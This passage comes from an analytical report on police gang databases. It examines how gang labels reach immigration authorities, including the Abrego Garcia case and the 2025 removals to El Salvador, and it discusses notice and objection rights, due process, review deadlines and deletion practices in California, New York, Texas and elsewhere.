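| Intelligence-sharing hub | Boston | Homeland Security agencies ask for gang records through a regional center |

Chicago's figure averages about nine searches a day. Many of those searches may have found nothing, but in at least one case ICE used an entry to arrest a man whom the city later admitted it had listed by mistake. Chicago's Welcoming City Ordinance limited police cooperation with immigration authorities, but at the time of the inspector general's 2019 review it did not protect people whom police had linked to gangs.

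Names can reach federal agencies even when a city refuses to share its list. New York's state police run a separate gang database of more than 5,100 entries. Any police agency in the state can submit names to it, and the state police then consider sending them on to the FBI's file. California passed a law in 2017 against using CalGang for immigration enforcement, yet the Los Angeles County sheriff's office may still share it with Homeland Security. State officials told The Intercept that users must record their reason for each login and that these records are regularly audited. An auditor can check the stated reason but would have to follow the information into federal files to learn how officials used it.

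Funding can also pressure police to share information. In a leaked 2013 email, an employee of Maryland's intelligence-sharing center warned police in Washington, D.C., that refusing to connect their gang database could affect funding for their analysts. In 2017, ICE detained a high-school student after receiving an entry from that database. The entry recorded that he had admitted to being in a gang, which his lawyer denied.

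Police have good reason to share gang labels with federal agencies. Some gangs operate across borders, and an immigration officer who is about to arrest a violent man needs to know he is violent. But an immigration case can be decided on much weaker proof than a criminal trial, so a label that a prosecutor would have to verify may go unchallenged.

### Kilmar Abrego Garcia

Kilmar Abrego Garcia left El Salvador for the United States as a teenager. In March 2019, police in Prince George's County, Maryland, arrested him outside a hardware store. An officer filled in a gang interview sheet that identified him as a member of MS-13, based on an unnamed informant's word, a hoodie and a Chicago Bulls cap. The officer described the clothing as "indicative of the Hispanic gang culture". The informant placed him in a branch of the gang in New York, where his lawyers said he had never lived. Police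 did not charge him with a crime, but they submitted the sheet to a gang registry that has since closed and handed him to ICE.

An immigration judge refused to release him on bond, partly because of the sheet. She was reluctant to rely on the clothes but accepted the informant's claim because police had described the informant as proven and reliable. An appeals board upheld her decision. According to the family's later lawsuit, his lawyer tried to question the officer who wrote the sheet but learned that the department had suspended him. That officer later pleaded guilty to misconduct in an unrelated matter, which damages his credibility but does not prove that the sheet was false.

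In October 2019, another immigration judge barred the government from deporting Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, where a gang had threatened his family. He received a work permit and lived in Maryland under federal supervision for more than five years.

ICE detained him in March 2025 as he drove home with his five-year-old son, and within days flew him to a prison in El Salvador despite the 2019 ruling that protected him. An ICE official called this an administrative error and told the court that staff had acted in good faith, on the basis of a removal order and his "purported membership in MS-13". The label was not the only cause, since officials had also overlooked the 2019 ruling. But the government's explanation still included the claim that a police officer had written on the sheet six years earlier.

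Judges who examined the claim in 2025 gave it little weight. Paula Xinis, a federal judge in Maryland, wrote that the evidence amounted to the hat, the hoodie and a vague, uncorroborated allegation. The Supreme Court said the government must work to bring him back. The government returned him in June and charged him with human smuggling over a 2022 traffic stop in Tennessee. When prosecutors argued that he should stay in jail, Judge Waverly Crenshaw wrote that the inferences needed to conclude that he was a gang member would "border on fanciful".

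In May 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed the smuggling case against Kilmar Ábrego García after finding evidence of vindictive prosecution, and the Justice Department appealed (ABC News, *A timeline of key events in Kilmar Ábrego García's fight*, 2026). Meanwhile, ICE tried to deport him to several African countries in turn. A court hearing on his removal to Liberia was scheduled for October but never took place (Associated Press, *A hearing on Kilmar Ábrego Garcia’s deportation case is abruptly canceled*, 2026). In November 2026 he left voluntarily for Spain.

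These rulings show that almost all the evidence that he belonged to MS-13 came from a single unnamed informant, and that this evidence was closely reviewed only after the government had deported him. They do not prove that he was never a member, and the government continued to say that he was.

### The March 2025 removals to El Salvador

On March 15, 2025, the U.S. government flew 238 Venezuelan men to El Salvador, accusing them of links to the gang Tren de Aragua. El Salvador held them in CECOT, a maximum-security prison. The U.S. government removed 137 of them under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, and the rest under ordinary immigration law. Under the Act, officers were to use the points form in the Department of Justice's validation guide to decide, without a hearing, who was a member of the gang.

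CBS News found no criminal record in the United States or abroad for 179 of the 238 men, or 75%. Most of the offenses it did find were non-violent, such as shoplifting, although about a dozen men were accused of serious crimes including murder and rape. ProPublica and its partners obtained the government's data, which showed US convictions for 32 men (13%), six of them for violent crimes. For 130 men, the data listed only immigration violations. The reporters also compared the men's names with about 1,400 on lists of suspected gang members kept by Venezuelan authorities and Interpol, and found no matches.

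These findings make it likely that many of the labels were wrong, though they don't show how many. If the men had been a carefully chosen group of gang members, we would expect more convictions and at least a few matching names. The findings don't prove that all the men were innocent of gang ties, because a gang member can avoid conviction and no list of members is complete.

Answering for the government, an ICE official told the court that staff had carefully vetted each man and that many had no US criminal record because they had been in the country only a short time. He added that the lack of specific information about each man "actually highlights the risk they pose". This argument assumes the men are gang members. If a criminal record confirms a man's membership and a clean record signals greater danger, neither can count in his favor.

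Local police data may have contributed to at least one removal. ICE arrested Francisco Garcia Casique, a Venezuelan barber living in Texas, in February 2025. According to USA Today's reporting, as summarized by The Intercept, his entry in a Texas gang database contained another man's photograph and appeared to confuse him with someone Dallas police had interviewed about a Mexican gang. ICE had direct access to the entry. It is unclear how much the entry influenced the decision to remove him, and federal officials insist that his removal was not a mistake.

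El Salvador released the men in July 2025, sending about 250 Venezuelans to Venezuela in exchange for 10 Americans, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's litigation record, *2025.03.14 Proclamation 10903*. One of the Venezuelans, Neiyerver Adrián Leon Rengel, is suing the United States for at least $1.3 million, saying officials wrongly identified him as a gang member. Human-rights groups have also filed an international petition on behalf of 18 of the men, alleging that they were tortured in the prison.

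### Where the litigation stands

The courts have been clearer about the right to contest a label than about the wartime law. In April 2025, the Supreme Court lifted a trial judge's order blocking removals because detainees had to sue in the district where the government was holding them. But it held that they were entitled to notice and a chance to challenge their removal. In May, it stopped further removals of a group in northern Texas because the government had given them too little notice.

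Judge James Boasberg in Washington ruled in December 2025 that the government had denied due process to the 137 men it had removed under the Act. In February 2026 he ordered the government to let the men return if they wished and to pay their airfare. Those who returned would be taken into US custody, where they could contest the gang claims. He also allowed the men to file challenges from abroad. The government appealed. Kunzelman (2026), in *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants*, reported that at a hearing on September 25, two of the three appeals judges seemed skeptical of a right to return. The panel did not indicate when it would rule.

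Boasberg also opened an inquiry into whether officials committed contempt. On the day of the flights, he had told the government to turn the planes around, but it handed the men to El Salvador. In April 2026, an appeals panel ordered him to end the inquiry, reasoning that his order had not clearly prohibited a transfer of custody. The full appeals court reheard the case on September 29 and often appeared deeply skeptical of the government's arguments, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). It too gave no date for a ruling.

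Courts have not settled whether the government could lawfully use the Act against a gang. A federal judge in Texas ruled in May 2025 that it could not, while one in Pennsylvania ruled that it could but required 21 days' notice. An appeals panel ruled against the government that September, but the full Fifth Circuit vacated that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case. On August 13, 2026, the full court dismissed the case without ruling on the question because the government had deported the three plaintiffs, according to ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026). Law360's *Full 5th Circ. Moots Challenge Of Trump's Use Of Enemies Act* reported that the government had deported them without using the Act.

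### Why copies survive deletion

When a police department deletes an entry from its database, it protects the person only from future searches of that database. Suppose a department lists a man in January. In February, the state copies the entry into a national file. In March, an immigration officer prints the search result for a case file, and in April another police force cites the label as a ground for its own entry. In June, the department deletes its entry as a mistake. The deletion changes none of the other records, and the other force's entry now looks like a separate source.

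Closing a whole database has the same limits. Chicago shut its gang database in 2023, The Intercept reported, but by then federal officers had been searching the city's data for years and could have kept what they found. In New York, even the original record stays in the underlying database. OIG-NYPD saw little or no policing benefit in keeping it and warned that hackers could expose the information, as they had exposed police records in other cities.

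The most effective control is to avoid making copies. An agency can answer each outside query from its live database, so that later users see any corrections. Some recipients will still need a copy, for example to brief officers before a dangerous arrest. The copy should show when and why the entry was made and include an expiry date, and the recipient should have to check the live entry again before using the copy to detain someone.

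An agency that shares copies of its entries needs to know where they went. The disclosure log required by 28 CFR Part 23 provides that record, and the rule also requires the agency to tell recipients when it corrects an error. Chicago shared its data with more than 500 outside agencies and had no agreements with them, so it would have struggled to send these notices, and even more to make recipients act on them.

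Written agreements can fill that gap if they limit how recipients may use the data, bar them from passing it on without consent, and require them to delete or correct their copies within a set number of days. Chicago's inspector general recommended formal agreements and regular audits of outside users. OIG-NYPD recommended that New York's police publish the names of the agencies they may share with. The names would also show a listed person's lawyer where to start looking for copies.

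An agreement is only useful if the sending agency can enforce it. A city can cut off a neighboring police force that breaks the rules, but it has little power to make a federal agency erase a file, and another law may require that agency to keep it. A department that does not want its labels used in deportation cases is therefore safest withholding them from any system that immigration officers can search, although other police forces using that system will lose the information too.

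An assessor can test these controls with a sample of entries that the department has deleted as mistakes. Each agency in the disclosure log would search its own systems for the names and report what it found. If the labels still appear, the assessor can check whether the department failed to send a correction or the agency ignored it. The search should also cover paper case files where possible, because an immigration judge is more likely to see a printout than the database it came from.

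## Checking notice and the right to object

Often only the listed person can expose a false listing, and they can do so only if they know about it. A man may be able to show, for example, that he was in the hospital on the day an officer placed him at a gang meeting, or that the nickname in the file belongs to his cousin.

The right to object works only if police notify the person and state the grounds for the listing. Police also need a deadline for answering an objection, someone outside the unit that made the entry should decide it, and the person must be able to appeal a refusal. Of these requirements, stating the grounds most affects the quality of the objection. If a letter says only that a teenager meets the criteria, he has to prove that he is not in a gang, which is close to impossible. If it says that an officer saw him with two gang members outside a particular building on May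 3, he can answer that he lives there.

To check whether police give notice and respect the right to object, an assessor takes a random sample of recent entries, looks for a notice in each file, and compares its date and wording with the entry. The assessor then follows every objection from the past few years to its final decision and notes who made it.

### How California's rules developed

From January 2014, California police had to write to a juvenile and a parent before adding the juvenile to a shared gang database. The letter had to give the basis for the label and explain the right to contest it. Police could withhold the letter if it would compromise an investigation or the juvenile's health or safety. The family could send documents contesting the label. The agency that had applied the label decided whether to keep it and, according to Justia's *2015 California Code* (2015), had 60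 days to answer.

A second law extended these rights to adults from January 2017. It shortened the deadline to 30 days and required agencies to explain a refusal. It also gave people the right to appeal to the superior court, the state's main trial court, within 90 days, as Justia's *2016 California Code* (2016) shows.

Lawmakers later decided that a request counts as refused if the agency doesn't answer within 30 days, according to the version of the law in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021). The person can then go to court, but the agency can also refuse a request by ignoring it, which avoids giving the reasons required in a written refusal. If silence led to removal instead, police would bear the consequences of their own delay.

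People can also ask an agency whether they are in CalGang. If they are, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 754* requires the reply to name the gang and explain how to contest the label and petition a court.

At the first stage, the person has to persuade the agency that it is wrong, but the burden of proof changes later in the process. OIG-NYPD, which compared California's rules with New York's, listed the kinds of evidence people can submit, including community service, participation in gang-intervention programs and covered-up tattoos. This evidence is more useful to someone who has left a gang than to someone who never joined one.

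In court, the police must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the person is an active member, associate or affiliate. This standard is higher than "more likely than not" but lower than "beyond reasonable doubt". It is also far higher than the reasonable suspicion needed to list someone, so a court can still reject an entry that police were entitled to make.

The judge relies mainly on the basis police gave for the label and the documents the person submitted. The Daily Journal's *Navigating evidence in CalGang petitions for removal* reported that in some early cases, police explained their basis in short, vague letters. Such a letter makes it hard for the person to respond but also leaves the police with little evidence to offer the judge.

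### What the letters to families said

The California State Auditor checked 129 records of juveniles whom the Los Angeles and Santa Ana police had added after the 2014 law took effect. Police had followed the notice rules for only 35 (27%). Los Angeles sent no letter in 29 cases and sent it only after adding the juvenile in 50, sometimes more than a month late. Santa Ana broke the rules in all 15 of its cases because it had misread the law and wrote only to the parents, which is a milder failure because those families did find out.

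The letters gave families very little information. Los Angeles wrote that officers had contact with the child that "met the minimum criteria" for a gang label. Santa Ana listed several possible grounds, such as associating with gang members or spending time in gang areas, without saying which ones applied. Some parents replied only that their child was not in a gang. Others sent references from school principals and church leaders, which could not show whether an officer had misidentified the child or misread a tattoo.

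A Santa Ana commander defended the letters' vague wording. He said that details would lead to arguments about particular encounters, or encourage juveniles to stop certain behavior only to avoid detection. He saw the letters as a way to start a conversation about keeping the child out of gangs. The auditor replied that parents needed to know what had happened for that conversation to be productive. A family could also expose a mistake by arguing about a particular encounter.

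Few families objected, but some of those who did succeeded:

| Agencies, January 2014 to October 2015 | Juveniles | Objections | Removed after objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 381 | 5 | 0 |
| Santa Ana | 140 | 19 | 7 |
| Statewide survey | 1,705 | 47 | 15 |

Santa Ana may have received more objections because it wrote to parents again whenever it updated a record. In the statewide survey, about a third of objections led to removal, even though many families may have had little to respond to. This shows that reviewing objections could change the result, but not that a third of all the labels were wrong, since families with strong cases were probably more likely to object.

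The law also led police to list fewer juveniles. The number added to CalGang fell by 48% between 2013 and 2014, and Sonoma and Santa Clara counties stopped adding them. Sonoma's gang sergeant cited the paperwork and said that parents often refused to believe their children were involved with gangs. The auditor warned that decisions to stop adding juveniles made CalGang less useful against gang violence. But if most of the missing entries would have rested on weak evidence, the police lost little useful information. An assessor could test this by comparing the evidence for juvenile entries from before and after the law.

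### Why so few people ask for removal

In the adult law's first year, 16 people asked for removal and one succeeded, according to KPBS's *Report Few People Gain Removal CalGang Database*. The figures below for later years come from the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Annual Report on CalGang for 2018* and its editions for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

| Period | Removal requests | Granted | Court petitions decided | Records in CalGang at the end |
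|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 to October 2018 | 53 | 11 | 3 | 88,670 |
| October 2019 to September 2020 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 45,336 |
| October 2021 to September 2022 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 24,031 |
| October 2022 to September 2023 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 19,146 |
| October 2023 to September 2024 | 25 | 4 | 0 | 13,691 |

In the year to September 2024, there was about one request for every 550 records. This low rate does not prove that the labels are right, though police might take it that way. People may also stay silent because they never received a letter, did not understand it, saw no harm in the label or expected the police to refuse. Only 28 people or their lawyers asked that year whether they were listed at all.

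State audits suggest that removal requests miss most of the faulty records. That year, the California Department of Justice audited 743 records and failed 15 (2%). At that rate, about 275 records in the whole database would have been faulty, though this estimate is rough because the audited records may not have been typical. Agencies granted four removal requests in the same year.

The process may also discourage people. The Urban Peace Institute, a Los Angeles group that campaigns for changes to CalGang, represented about a dozen of the 53 people who requested removal in 2018. Courthouse News reported that, according to the group, most agencies had not answered its initial requests for information and court clerks did not know how to file the petitions. Some agencies required an interview with gang-unit sergeants, according to Voice of San Diego's *Few People Have Successfully Removed Themselves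 From State Gang Database* (2019). A wrongly listed person might reasonably fear that the interview would give police new material for the file.

Results also varied by agency. In 2018, Los Angeles police refused all 15 of the requests they received, while the San Bernardino County sheriff granted three of 18, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The LAPD branded them as gang associates* (2020). Other agencies granted eight of the remaining 20 (40%). The Los Angeles cases may have been weaker, but 15 refusals out of 15 are a good reason for someone outside the department to reread the files. A police spokesman said in 2020 that the department planned to review them.

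To find out why few people object, an assessor could contact a random sample of recently listed people and ask whether they received a notice, whether they understood it, and why they did or did not object. If most never received one, the assessor can infer almost nothing about the list's accuracy from the number of objections.

### New York's promise to tell parents

New York's police agreed in 2023 to notify a parent or guardian within 60 days of adding a child to the gang database, unless that would interfere with an active investigation. Under the policy, a youth officer from the local precinct was to visit the family.

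Two years later, the New York City Department of Investigation found that the police had not completed a notification in any of the 80 files it examined, which covered every child added between October 2023 and mid-2024. In 53 cases (66%), the police had withheld notice because of an investigation, although the only explanation on 11 of those forms was "case open" or "case active". The inspectors described 17 other cases without a completed notification, although subtracting 53 from 80 gives 27. Three of the 17 files had a note that the parents had been told but lacked the required form.

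Police responded by planning to have the detective who nominates the child notify the parents. That detective knows the evidence and can answer a parent's questions, but also decides whether an investigation justifies withholding notice. The inspectors recommended regular internal audits to make sure the notifications take place.

The police rejected a proposal to let children and their parents appeal if the child had had no contact with police for a year. In 2023, the city had no process for anyone else to request removal from the database either.

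For years, New Yorkers could not find out whether they were listed. From about 2018, the Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, filed about 550 requests under the state's freedom-of-information law. Police refused about 98% of them, OIG-NYPD found, and rejected every appeal until October 2022. They argued, regardless of what a file contained, that releasing it would reveal non-routine investigative techniques. Even a person listed for admitting membership during questioning could not see the record, although questioning suspects is routine police work.

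The Legal Aid Society filed five lawsuits over these refusals. All five settled, and most of the settlements revealed at least some information. In late 2022, the police said they would generally release redacted files unless disclosure could jeopardize an investigation or reveal sensitive information. But they rejected a recommendation to put this in a written policy, so they can return to the old practice without announcing a change.

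### When people have to ask

Chicago's police had no process for appealing a gang label when the city's inspector general reviewed their records in 2019. In 2020, the police settled a lawsuit by promising to let people ask whether they were listed and to create an appeals process. The city council assigned appeals to the Chicago Police Board, a civilian body outside the department, in November 2021, but a year later the police still had not launched the database the new rules would cover. Chicago shut its gang database in 2023.

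UNJUST, a group that campaigns against discriminatory policing, and the musician Awate Suleiman sued London's Metropolitan Police over its Gangs Violence Matrix, which the force has since discontinued. Under a settlement announced in November 2022, the force accepted that it had operated the matrix unlawfully and in breach of people's right to private life. It agreed that, in most cases, it would tell people who asked whether they were listed. This was better than refusing to answer, but it did not help people who had no reason to suspect they were listed.

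Letting people ask whether they are listed takes fewer police resources than notifying everyone, and it may be enough for adults whom officers have already confronted about gang membership. It works badly for children, who are unlikely to file a records request. Few American cities let people contest a gang label. Of the 37 police departments that OIG-NYPD reviewed, only four did.

### What the US Constitution may require

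American courts often decide how much procedure the government owes someone by using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). In that case, the Supreme Court held that officials could stop a man's disability benefits without first holding a hearing, because he could respond in writing beforehand and have a full hearing later. The test weighs three things:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the current procedure, and how much an added safeguard would reduce it
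- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

A person must first show that the government has taken away a liberty or property interest. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police in Kentucky had sent shopkeepers a flyer that named a man as an active shoplifter, although no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not entitle him to due process. Courts may therefore never apply the *Mathews* test to a gang label that officers merely see on a screen. A due process claim is much stronger if the label leads to detention or the loss of a job.

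In *Vasquez v. Rackauckas* (2013), a federal appeals court applied the test to people in Orange County, California, whom police had placed under a gang injunction without a hearing. The order restricted where they could go and whom they could meet. The court ruled for them, partly because officials can easily make mistakes about who belongs to a gang. The injunction restricted people much more than a database entry alone does, so the ruling does not establish a right to a hearing for everyone on a list.

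If a gang label affects a protected interest, the evidence on error supports more procedure. California's auditor found unsupported entries, and about a third of families' objections in its survey succeeded. Reviewing more objections would add little work. CalGang gained 1,600 records in the year to September 2024. If 10% of those people objected and each review took four hours, agencies across the state would spend 640 hours a year on reviews, about a third of one full-time job.

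Under *Mathews*, more serious consequences call for stronger safeguards. A letter with specific grounds and a written reply might be enough for an entry that only helps detectives find old reports. Before officials use the same label to detain or deport someone, the person should have a hearing and a chance to challenge the evidence.

A right to object also has to cover every list the police keep. A federal court ruling in 1994 required police in Portland, Oregon, to notify people on their gang list and let them appeal. In 2018, the city auditor found that the police kept a second, undisclosed list without these protections. Someone who won an appeal against the first list could still have been on the second.

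### Protecting investigations and informants

Police have two serious objections to notice. A letter may prompt a suspect to destroy evidence or stop using a phone that detectives are monitoring. The grounds it gives for listing him may also reveal who informed on him, and a gang may kill an informant.

California's experience suggests that police seldom need to withhold notice to protect an investigation. From 2014 to late 2015, Los Angeles recorded an exception to notice for only five juveniles, and Santa Ana recorded none. In the year to September 2024, agencies across the state withheld notice or documents five times. New York uses the exception far more often, at a rate of 66%. Its nominations come from specialist units that may be more likely to have active cases, but officers may also be using the exception too readily.

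Police also tell suspected gang members about their suspicions when it suits them. Since about 1989, Santa Ana police have warned juveniles that gang involvement could expose them to prosecution, and they have used the paperwork from those warnings to add people to CalGang. They evidently thought the benefits of a warning could outweigh the loss of secrecy.

Delaying notice is the simplest answer when an investigation is active. A supervisor could approve a 90-day delay and require the detective to justify any extension. After the first year, a judge or outside reviewer would decide. Without an end date, police can withhold notice indefinitely by saying the case is still open. But delay does not protect an informant, who may be in as much danger after the case closes.

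To protect informants, police can send a summary of the grounds that leaves out identifying details. California law lets them withhold information that other laws protect, according to Justia's *2016 California Code* (2016). Suppose an informant says that a man collected money for a gang at a barbecue on June 10. If only four people were there, mentioning the barbecue could identify the informant. Police could instead write that a source had reported him collecting money for the gang that summer. But if the man was in another state on June 10, he would not know from the summary that this could help him rebut the claim.

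An independent reviewer who can read the whole file, such as a judge or a lawyer with no ties to the police, can fill part of that gap. The reviewer can check whether the informant has been reliable before and whether the second source is really independent. The reviewer could also ask the man where he was throughout June, without revealing which date matters, and compare his answer with the file. But the reviewer cannot ask about a fact that nobody in the process knows is important, such as a grudge between the man and the informant.

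These methods work best together. Police could delay the notice while an investigation is active, then send the fullest summary that is safe and let an outside reviewer check what they left out. If the summary has to be so vague that the person cannot answer it, the reviewer should give the secret evidence less weight and require other support for the label.

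## Checking review dates and deletion

Most people who join a gang eventually leave, so an entry that was right when police made it can become wrong. An assessor needs to know how soon police must review each record, what justifies keeping it, and where the information goes when a person comes off the list.

### How quickly an entry goes stale

*Gang Membership Between Ages 5 and 17 Years in the United States* (Pyrooz and Sweeten, 2015) used a national survey that interviewed the same young people about once a year and asked whether they belonged to a gang. It estimated that the country had about 1,059,000 juvenile gang members in 2010, and that 401,000 young people joined a gang that year and 378,000 left one. The margins of error are wide, and the number who left could be anywhere from 199,000 to 599,000. If total membership stays roughly level, dividing it by the number who leave each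 year gives an average stay of about 2.8 years. Other surveys that follow young people over time put the typical stay at two years or less, although some people stay much longer and others leave and rejoin.

Suppose police list 100 people who really are gang members, and members leave at a constant rate. If membership lasts two years on average, the share still in the gang after *t* years is e^(−t/2). The table also shows the result for an average of four years.

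| Years since entry | Still members, two-year average | Still members, four-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 61% |
| 3 | 22% | 47% |
| 5 | 8% | 29% |

The four-year column may be closer to the truth for some police lists. Pyrooz and Sweeten point out that police records tend to cover older and more criminally involved members and to miss young people who try out a gang briefly. The rate of leaving may also vary with embeddedness, or how closely a person is tied into the gang's network. Pyrooz, Sweeten and Piquero (2013) examined embeddedness in *Continuity and Change in Gang Membership and Gang Embeddedness*. If the most embedded members stay longest, many of the real members on a list will leave the gang in the first year or two, while a small core will stay much longer. But even with a four-year average, about seven in ten entries would be stale after five years.

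### How renewal can defeat a deadline

A five-year limit removes few people if almost anything restarts the five years. Suppose any recorded police contact restarts them, and a listed person has a 30% chance of such a contact each year. The chance of going five years without one is 0.7 to the fifth power, so only about 17% of people leave the list at the first five-year date. If the yearly chance never changed, the average person would stay listed for about 16 years. The yearly chance would probably fall as people grew older, but officers may also stop people more often because they are on the list.

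Of the 100 members in the example, 83 would still be on the list after five years. If members stay in a gang for two years on average, only about eight of the 100 would still be in it, so at least 75 of the 83 labels would be out of date. If the five-year period restarted only after an event with a 5% chance of happening each year, such as an arrest for a serious gang crime, 77% of people would come off the list at the first review date.

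The grounds for renewal therefore matter at least as much as the number of years, and they vary widely.

| List | Review or expiry | What keeps a person on the list |
|---|---|---|
| CalGang, 2016 policy | Five years | New entry criteria, which restart the five years |
| New York, before October 2023 | Three years for adults, two for minors, and on the 23rd and 28th birthdays | No written test |
| New York, since October 2023 | Three years for adults, two for minors | Certain arrests; parole or probation; custody |
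| TxGANG, Texas | Five years for adults, two for people aged 10 to 16 | Evidence that the person still meets the entry criteria |

In 2019, Chicago police planned to move all their existing gang data into a new system, which would have kept gang labels regardless of their age.

Under the CalGang policy, an officer who saw a listed man in a gang area could record a new criterion and keep the entry in the database for another five years. If the man lived in that area, his entry might never reach its purge date.

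### What New York accepted as a reason

In its 2023 report, OIG-NYPD found that more than 90% of the entries police had reviewed stayed on the list because of some kind of police contact. The department had no written definition of a qualifying contact. One child, listed at 13 or 14, stayed on because detectives wanted to question the child as a witness. Other people stayed on because their social-media accounts were still online. Police renewed at least three minors' entries because they were less than three years old, although minors' entries were due for review after two years. Police had added one of these minors at 15 and renewed the entry at 17, with no police contact or gang-related posts on file to justify the renewal.

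Since October 2023, police have had to remove a person at review unless the person is in custody, is on parole or probation, or has been arrested for a violent crime, for possessing a weapon or for a crime that furthered the group's activities. The change lowered the renewal rate in the sample that the New York City Department of Investigation examined in 2025. Police had kept 185 of 219 adults (84%) on the list at reviews before the new rule, but 55 of 100 afterward.

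The new grounds for renewal are still poor evidence of current gang membership. A man who has left his gang can be arrested after a family fight. Someone on long probation for an old offense can stay on the list through several reviews without doing anything further. Reviewers had also attached no documents to the renewal forms to prove the arrest, parole or custody, and the same officer signed each form as both the reporting officer and the reviewing supervisor.

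New York courts seal many arrest records when a case ends in the person's favor, and state law bars police from using sealed records, with narrow exceptions. The inspectors found ten renewals based on arrests that were sealed by the time of the inspection. Four of the arrests had already been sealed when police renewed the entry, and courts sealed the other six later. All four renewals based on already sealed arrests came before the department issued written instructions against the practice. The NYPD's February 2026 policy addresses arrests sealed after a renewal by requiring a check every six months on people renewed because of an arrest.

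### Late and missing reviews in New York

Good criteria for renewing an entry don't help if police don't carry out the reviews. In its random sample of 494 entries, OIG-NYPD found 211 completed reviews, of which 193 were late. Another 179 entries were overdue for review. Police had therefore reviewed only 18 of these 390 entries (5%) on time.

Completed reviews were 69 days late on average, 29 days for adults and 189 for minors. Those averages understate the delays because they leave out reviews that had not happened. In the inspectors' separate sample of 19 children listed at 13 or 14, two entries from 2014 were about six years overdue for review. Police had removed only one of the 19, who had been killed in a shooting the year before.

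One detective handled all the reviews as well as new entries, and typically had 400 to 450 entries to review each day, which would leave little more than a minute for each. But at that pace the detective could have reviewed the whole list in about eight weeks, so the figure may be the size of the queue rather than the number of reviews completed each day.

The 2025 follow-up found longer delays. Of 379 entries, police had reviewed 23 by the due date and 205 within the next six months. The other 151 were at least six months late, including two that were more than five years late. For people listed as minors, only one of 59 reviews was on time.

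The department blamed a coding error for the delays to minors' reviews. When someone listed at 16 or 17 turned 18 before the two-year review, the software applied the three-year adult period. This could affect most children on the list, since 83% of those listed as minors in December 2022 had been 16 or 17 when police added them. The software supplier had corrected the error by July 2025. But one extra year cannot explain delays of up to five years. In 2023, OIG-NYPD had described this extension as the department's practice, so the software may have been applying an old rule.

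In August 2025, the department told the inspectors that no review was more than eight days late. The following month, it reported 3,846 entries that the software had failed to queue for review when they were due. When officers reviewed these entries, they deactivated 3,478 (90%) and renewed 368. The deactivations equal almost two-thirds of the fall in the list's size between June 2024 and October 2025. Thousands of people had kept a label that the department's own rules no longer supported, though they had not necessarily left their gangs, because a member who avoids arrest also fails the test for renewal. In October, the department reported another coding error, which had affected the review dates of 1,959 more people, and promised quarterly checks of the software.

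### Impossible dates in California and Texas

The California State Auditor found more than 600 CalGang purge dates beyond the five-year limit. Over 250 of them were more than a century away, so the people listed would have died before the system deleted their records.

Texas had a less obvious version of the same fault. The Texas State Auditor's Office found that, as of November 2024, agencies had not reviewed 7,199 of the 65,832 records in TxGANG (11%) in the previous five years. Automatic deletion appeared to work, because no records were past their expiry dates, but those dates were set too late. Of the unreviewed records, 1,579 had gone at least ten years without a review, including 100 that had gone at least twenty. The auditor's summary gives a lower figure of 1,245 because it counts only records that had gone between ten and fifteen years.

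About 91% of the unreviewed records belonged to people who had been sent to prison. Texas law stops the retention clock during imprisonment, although the federal rule still requires a review every five years. The state calculates the new expiry date from the full sentence, even if the person gets out early. Suppose police list a man in January 2020 and a court sentences him to 12 years in January 2021. His sentence ends in 2033, and the four years left on the original clock then run until 2037. If he is paroled in 2025, his record can stay in the database for 12 years after his release without a review.

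The auditor had told the Department of Public Safety in August 2022 to require a review of these records every five years too. By the 2025 audit, the system reminded agencies when a review was due but did nothing if they ignored the reminder. The department agreed with the findings and said it would delete overdue records that agencies did not promptly review.

The remaining 654 unreviewed records contained invalid or unreliable data. One had a review date in 2998 and was due to expire in 3003. The department had built a report to identify records with errors but had not sent it to the agencies by mid-November 2024.

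An assessor should first calculate a new deadline from the person's age at entry, the original date and the last documented review, without relying on the stored one. Comparing the two deadlines for every record would catch the century-long errors in California, the prison extensions in Texas and the adult period that New York applied to minors. The assessor also has to establish which date the period runs from. Under the TxGANG manual, agencies were to count from the later of submission and last review, but the software counted from the day an officer identified the person as a gang member.

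### What happens to a removed record

Police departments use words such as "purge", "deletion" and "removal" loosely. Of the department policies OIG-NYPD compared, only Denver's defined "purge" precisely, as destroying the paper file and permanently deleting the information from the intelligence unit's computer systems.

New York deactivates entries but keeps the files. The label no longer appears in searches, and the 2026 policy describes the former affiliation as "permanently hidden". To list the person again, police must start a new nomination and cannot rely on the old entry.

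Instead of erasing a record, a department can archive it by moving it to a separate store that officers cannot search. A few named staff can open it for a stated purpose, such as an audit or a lawsuit. Immediate erasure protects privacy best, but it can destroy the evidence that a wrongly listed person needs to sue, or that an auditor needs to trace a dishonest officer's other entries. A department could archive removed records for a fixed period and then erase them, except for any file needed in a pending case.

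An assessor can test what removal means in practice by searching for a sample of removed names from the user accounts of a patrol officer, a detective and an administrator. If the patrol officer still sees a gang name, the department has not even deactivated the entry. The department has not erased an entry that the administrator can still restore.

### The case for a long memory

Police have good reasons to keep information about gangs for longer than a few years. The National Gang Center, a US Justice Department resource, describes gang violence as cyclical. A rivalry may go quiet until one gang moves into the other's territory, which leads to a shooting and then to retaliation. Members also come home from prison, sometimes to the same streets and enemies. New York police told OIG-NYPD that a central database preserves knowledge that would otherwise be lost when officers retire or transfer.

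But much of that knowledge concerns groups. The National Gang Center notes that gangs persist in many places even though their members constantly change. A department can keep a history of a feud, including its locations, causes and past shootings, without keeping a current gang label on everyone who belonged to either side ten years ago. Detectives would still have arrest records and case files if an old member became a suspect.

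The department could schedule a review shortly before a prisoner's actual release date and ask what he has done recently. The Texas department has proposed a similar check, at least every five years or near the end of the sentence, whichever comes first. But its check would confirm only that the person was still in prison, which does not show that he is still in a gang.

Deletion is hardest to decide when a man has left a gang but his old rivals still want to kill him. Removing his gang label could make it harder for an officer to recognize the danger. Police could replace the label with a record of the specific threat against him, its source and a short expiry date. An officer who searched his name would then see that he was a possible victim who needed a warning.

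### Letting records lapse by default

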